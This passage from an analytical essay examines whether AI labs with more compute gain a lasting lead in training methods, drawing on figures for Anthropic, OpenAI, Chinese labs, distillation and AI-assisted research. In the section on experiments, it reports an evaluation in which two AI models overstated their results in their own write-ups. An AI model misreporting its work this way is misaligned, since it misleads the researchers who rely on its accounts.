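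Tadepalli tested the same assumption and found that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In the formula, the 80% is AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together, so it corresponds to 64% of the whole in the table. He also calculated that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays under 75% even when the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. Complements favour his side because a lab then gains less from faster researchers if it has no additional chips.

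Another objection is that Anthropic couldn't move compute between projects quickly enough. Tadepalli replies that for AI to get 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He would be "shocked" if leading labs did not constantly think about how to divide their compute. But long-term contracts and delays in building data centres can hold back even a lab that knows what it wants.

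### Did Anthropic's research compute grow faster than usual?

The argument so far concerns what a sensible lab would do. Anthropic's research compute was already growing quickly before AI agents became useful, so only growth above that trend can help explain why progress sped up.

The public figures show no clear jump in compute growth in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's average monthly spending on research compute was roughly 2.9 times its 2025 average. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, it would have risen 2.8-fold over the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods. This fits Davidson's claim that compute growth had not accelerated.

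Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost 80% in the third quarter, from about $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion, compared with the 41% increase expected from the old trend. Some of the new capacity presumably went to customers, and chips that arrived in September can't have done much for models that METR assessed in October. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't tell how much of the new capacity went to experiments.

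Estimates of researcher productivity are another check. If research compute rose in step with labour, AI only had to make researchers 2 to 3 times as productive to produce the speed-up in methods that Cotra describes. If compute stayed on trend, it had to make them 4 to 9 times as productive. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 fits Tadepalli's account, and the staff's own estimate of 12 fits Cotra's. But Kwa's figure covers only coding and dates from several months earlier, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR study, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about as much.

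Part of the dispute is about what counts as an effect of AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the benefit of additional research compute as an effect of AI, because Anthropic would have had little use for the compute without AI. That is a fair way to estimate what would have happened without AI agents, but the wrong way to estimate how much a lab that already has agents would lose if it lacked research compute.

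The loss could be large for that lab. Suppose two labs start out equal and both get agents that make their researchers three times as productive. The lab that can triple its research compute becomes three times as fast, while the one that can't buy any more becomes 1.8 times as fast. Even if each lab's compute stays the same, faster research widens an existing gap sooner. In the two-lab model with a constant pace, doubling the pace of both labs makes the richer lab's methods 4 times as efficient as its rival's after one year, instead of twice as efficient.

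The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as its best earlier sustained rate and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By Tadepalli's accounting, AI's direct contribution would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

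### What agents can do and what they cost

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, it estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring can save compute as well as labour, because an agent that notices a broken run at night can stop it before it wastes hours of chip time.

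But agents run on chips too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is well above the $350,000 that a junior research scientist at the company earns. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 GPUs for a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but running agents still leaves fewer chips for experiments.

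In the snapshot that Anthropic published in September 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of research compute. If all of that compute would otherwise have gone to experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that losing it would slow research by about 6%. Agents would make up for this if they raised researchers' productivity by 11%, which is far less than any of the estimates above. Using compute for agents therefore seems worthwhile at this level.

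The bargain gets worse as agents take over more of the research, because a shortage of chips then limits labour as well as experiments.

### Experiments without good judgement

Agents that can run experiments may still be poor at choosing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

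These budgets were sizable by historical standards. At the price and speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, even $2,000 would buy about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 30 times what Barnett estimates for all the training runs in the original Transformer paper. Small experiments use chips less efficiently, so the true multiple would be lower, but the models still had more than enough compute to discover something important if they had known what to try.

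Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. Their training data already included that method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. Epoch did not compare a range of budgets, so its test doesn't show whether the two models that failed would have succeeded with a hundred times the compute. It does show that spending on experiments can achieve very little when the researcher has poor ideas, which supports Sutskever's view that good judgement is scarce.

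The test is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose many of the ideas. In April 2026 the company said, as quoted by Kwa, that acceleration from AI was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, so researchers no longer hesitate to try a weak idea because of the coding effort.

Making code easier to write therefore increases the demand for compute. In the hypothetical budget of 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments, the larger lab ran 1,000 first trials, which used 10% of its compute. If agents helped its researchers run ten times as many first trials of the same size, those trials alone would use the whole budget. The lab would have to buy more chips, shrink the trials or get better at rejecting ideas before testing them.

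## Have compute-rich labs kept a lead in methods?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, forecasts that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead.

In the two-lab model, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to 41-fold in two years. If the leader's training compute grows 4.1-fold and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. A tenfold gap then equals about 11 months of the leader's progress, and a 41-fold gap about 18 months. If the forecast is right and no discoveries leak, the record should show the smaller lab falling roughly seven months further behind in two years.

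People who think discoveries leak expect a stable lag instead, as long as the smaller lab can keep copying its rival's methods.

### How discoveries spread

The simplest way for methods to spread between labs is publication. The Muon optimizer first appeared on a website in 2024. Moonshot adopted it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek for V4 in April 2026. But the leading American labs mostly don't publish their methods.

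Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on OpenAI's scaling laws in 2020 and helped found Anthropic the next year. Meta tried to hire people with this kind of knowledge in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab that hires this way also gains the researcher's skill and judgement, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from a rival's secrets.

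Seeing a rival succeed can be enough to persuade a lab to put people and chips into an approach that had looked too risky. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives two examples. DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it with little public information. After OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, several labs released their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview.

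In the two-lab model, delays of four and seven months would put the follower's methods behind by factors of only 1.4 and 1.9. But both examples are famous successes that other labs could see from outside and had strong reasons to copy. Rivals can learn much less from outside about a better way to filter training data.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a trailing lab copy what a model can do without learning how its developer trained it. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic has an interest in this accusation, since it repeats it in *2028* to argue for tighter controls on China's access to American technology.

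It doesn't take much data. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. By the rule of six, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of what R1 took in total. The follower still needs a pretrained model to start from. Ho compares R1 with distilled versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba:

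| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on competition mathematics but does little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Any estimate of how much compute distillation saves therefore depends on the test. Ho finds that distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

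Broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so Ho treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

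Followers face other limits too. A lab that distils may get a model that does well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Ho also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who says strong reasoning in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower still has to build and run itself. A leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers.

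### Copying runs both ways

Ho is doubtful about copying partly because the leaders copy too. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but many others leave universities for large companies. Economists who study innovation think such spillovers matter a great deal, though Ho doubts even they would expect spillovers to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

Ho's argument is convincing about which lab has the better model. If both labs copy everything from each other, the one with ten times the chips keeps that advantage. But their methods would then be about equally good, so the compute lead would not turn into the lead in methods that the compounding forecast predicts.

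The forecast holds only if the compute-rich lab learns more from its rivals than they learn from it. Secrecy could create this imbalance. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports that Anthropic's researchers can read, while Anthropic publishes much less about its own training. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, helps followers instead, because a leader gains little from copying a weaker model.

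### How far behind the smaller labs are

Ho found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index by a roughly constant lag up to April 2026. Chinese models, many of which are open, had not fallen far behind either. Estimates of the lag are imprecise. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed by three to six months.

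A lag of three to six months is short for a lab with a tenth of the compute. At the growth rates used above, it corresponds to a 1.9- to 3.5-fold gap in effective compute. DeepSeek's estimate may be too favorable to its own model, and distilled models can do better on benchmarks than in actual use. But even a lag twice as long would be about what a tenfold gap in compute would produce with no difference in methods.

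The trend in the compute gap is less clear. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho guesses that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese labs has held steady. The gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. DeepSeek's record is consistent with some widening. Its pretraining compute grew 2.9-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.3-fold a year, compared with an estimated 4.1-fold a year for notable models in general.

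A constant lag alongside a constant compute gap fits several theories:

- Extra experiments help little. Both labs improve their methods at the same pace, and the lag comes entirely from the smaller lab's smaller training runs.
- The rich lab finds methods faster, but the other lab copies them after a fixed delay.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the rich lab's lead in methods has already levelled off.
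- Distillation ties the smaller lab's models to the leader's, whatever happens to their methods.

The record is evidence against the version of the argument in which compute-rich labs keep finding methods faster and few of those methods leak. Anthropic implicitly accepts this in *2028*, which attributes the small gap to the talent of China's researchers, loopholes in export controls, and distillation. It says that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because leaks can be blamed whenever the lag fails to grow.

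A better test would be to see how the lag changes when rivals lose access to a lab's models. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, which should have made it much harder to distil. But in June the company released Fable 5, which had the same pretraining loss, to the general public. Two months is too short to learn much from the lag.

The compute gap may also start to widen. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", and Ho noted in April that some measures already showed it widening. If the lag grows along with the compute gap, this will confirm that compute matters for building models. It will be weaker evidence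 of a lead in methods, because smaller training runs alone would also increase the lag.

### Five labs with plenty of chips

The compute-rich labs are easier to compare with one another, because export controls don't restrict any of them and all can afford large experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using for research and customers combined at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power).

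| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 35% |

The OpenAI figure is based on electrical capacity that the company disclosed. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The ranges for DeepMind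 and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and products such as advertising.

### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI throughout its rise. At the end of 2024 it had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of OpenAI's total. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute and used about half of its compute for research. This implies a research budget of roughly $8 billion, while Anthropic's was $4.1 billion.

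Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has published scores for both companies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them:

| Period | OpenAI model | Score | Anthropic model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 127 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | 142.5 | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 132.9 |
| First half of 2025 | o3 | 149 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 |
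| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so a three-point difference means little. The change since early 2025 is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had invented reasoning models, had about twice Anthropic's research budget and led by eight to ten points, but it lost that lead within two years.

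This counts against a strong version of the compounding forecast, but the two-lab model predicts only a small effect. In the model, a lab with half its rival's research compute falls behind by a factor of 1.3 in a year, or a little over a month of progress at the frontier, and one good idea could outweigh that. Comparisons between labs with similar budgets show how much other factors matter, but they are weak evidence about what happens to a lab with a tenth of the compute.

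In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI by copying. The comment points out that progress on the Epoch index sped up about twofold in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024 and says it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic was repeating OpenAI's speed-up more than a year later.

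The delay would then be much longer than the four months between o1 and R1. A lab can release its first reasoning model soon after a rival does and still take another year to get the full benefit of the method. But the data are sparse, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic's compute grew rapidly after its models had improved. Its revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed large deals for more chips in April and May. By the end of July, the run rate had reached a reported $65 billion, compared with more than $40 billion at OpenAI (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

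At the third-quarter rate that You reports, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the gap had narrowed a lot since 2025. But compute also took up more of Anthropic's revenue, rising from about 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

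OpenAI still had larger plans for future capacity than Anthropic. In *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, 龙 counted at least 14.8 gigawatts in the deals Anthropic had signed in the 11 months to September 2026, while OpenAI was aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030.

So the loop between better models and more chips helped the lab with less compute catch up.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, shows that having many chips is not enough to put a lab ahead. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, probably far more than any Chinese lab had. Yet in November 2026 Musk said that its then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Ho had already suggested that Grok 3 and 4 were probably inefficient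 for their size.

In May, the company agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for this and part of the larger Colossus 2. If the whole price were for Colossus 1, the rent would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, nearly three times the $2 assumed earlier.

A lab that expected its experiments to compound into a lead would be reluctant to sell the compute for them to a rival. SpaceXAI may have needed the money, and it was not giving up on compute, since it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But at that price, Anthropic evidently expected to get more out of the chips than SpaceXAI did, which fits the view that compute and good researchers are complements.

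Meta is a less certain case. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but used many of them to choose which posts and ads people see. It gave its AI lab priority only in late 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Meta's chips had not given it a lead in methods by then, but the lab had access to only some of them for most of that time, and its new team had had only a few months to turn experiments into a better model.

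Among these five labs, compute in 2025 was a poor predictor of which would have the best models in 2026. The third-largest user of compute reached the front, while the fourth and fifth were trying to catch up. But all the leading models came from labs with over a million H100-equivalents. Labs may need a lot of compute to lead, but among those that have it, differences in compute may not determine which one leads.

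### Anthropic's December disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) reported Anthropic's pretraining losses for the first time. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released his company's losses in November and proposed using them to set limits on AI development. Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

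According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that better algorithms had become the main source of improvement. He thinks a lab might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The budgets support his claim. At the price assumed earlier, the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 27 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training any released model that stayed under the limit therefore cost less than 4% of that amount.

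The training runs of released Claude models may therefore be closer in size to those of Chinese models than the companies' budgets suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining, so a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most about ten times as much, and possibly only two or three times as much. If such a model is still clearly better, the difference must come largely from methods and data, where Anthropic's much larger research budget would be expected to help. This is probably the best public evidence that experiment compute produces a lead in methods.

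This inference has some problems. Anthropic said "most", not all, and the exceptions may be its strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5 took the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Nesov considers possible, the size of the run could explain much of Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3.

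Nesov also speculates that Anthropic may have partly distilled one of its Opus models from the larger Mythos. The Opus training run would then look very efficient because its compute total would leave out the compute used to train Mythos. A smaller lab can't copy that approach unless it also has a strong teacher model, and the best one available may belong to a rival.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data. If he is right, Anthropic has the best training methods even though its research budget in 2025 was about half of OpenAI's. That would mean more experiment compute did not lead to better methods among the rich labs.

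### What the public record leaves out

Comparing released models may understate how far ahead the leaders are. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Claude models, which scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on Anthropic's index. The last is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best released model, or about two months of progress at the rate those three models improved. If Chinese labs release their best models immediately, their true lag is about two months longer than the public one. But Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and they may have unreleased models too.

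OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, whose loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has no score for that model on its own index, so it can't tell whether its best internal model is ahead. The two companies measure loss on different text, so outsiders can't compare their models' losses either.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretraining both improved unusually fast in 2026. Claude's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. It was 0.250 in April 2026 and fell to 0.225 in November's internal model. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's scores on capability tests did not accelerate as much.

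This could be the start of the widening that the forecast predicts. If the two labs found large savings in pretraining and kept them secret, followers would not yet have caught up, and Ho's data from April would be too old to show the effect. But loss also falls when a lab trains a larger model, so the curves don't measure methods alone. DeepSeek and Moonshot improved quickly in 2026 too, but published no comparable series of losses.

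The coming year may not be a clear test of whether compute-rich labs keep a lead. In late November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Chinese labs narrow the gap during that time, it may be because Anthropic, the leader, chose to wait.
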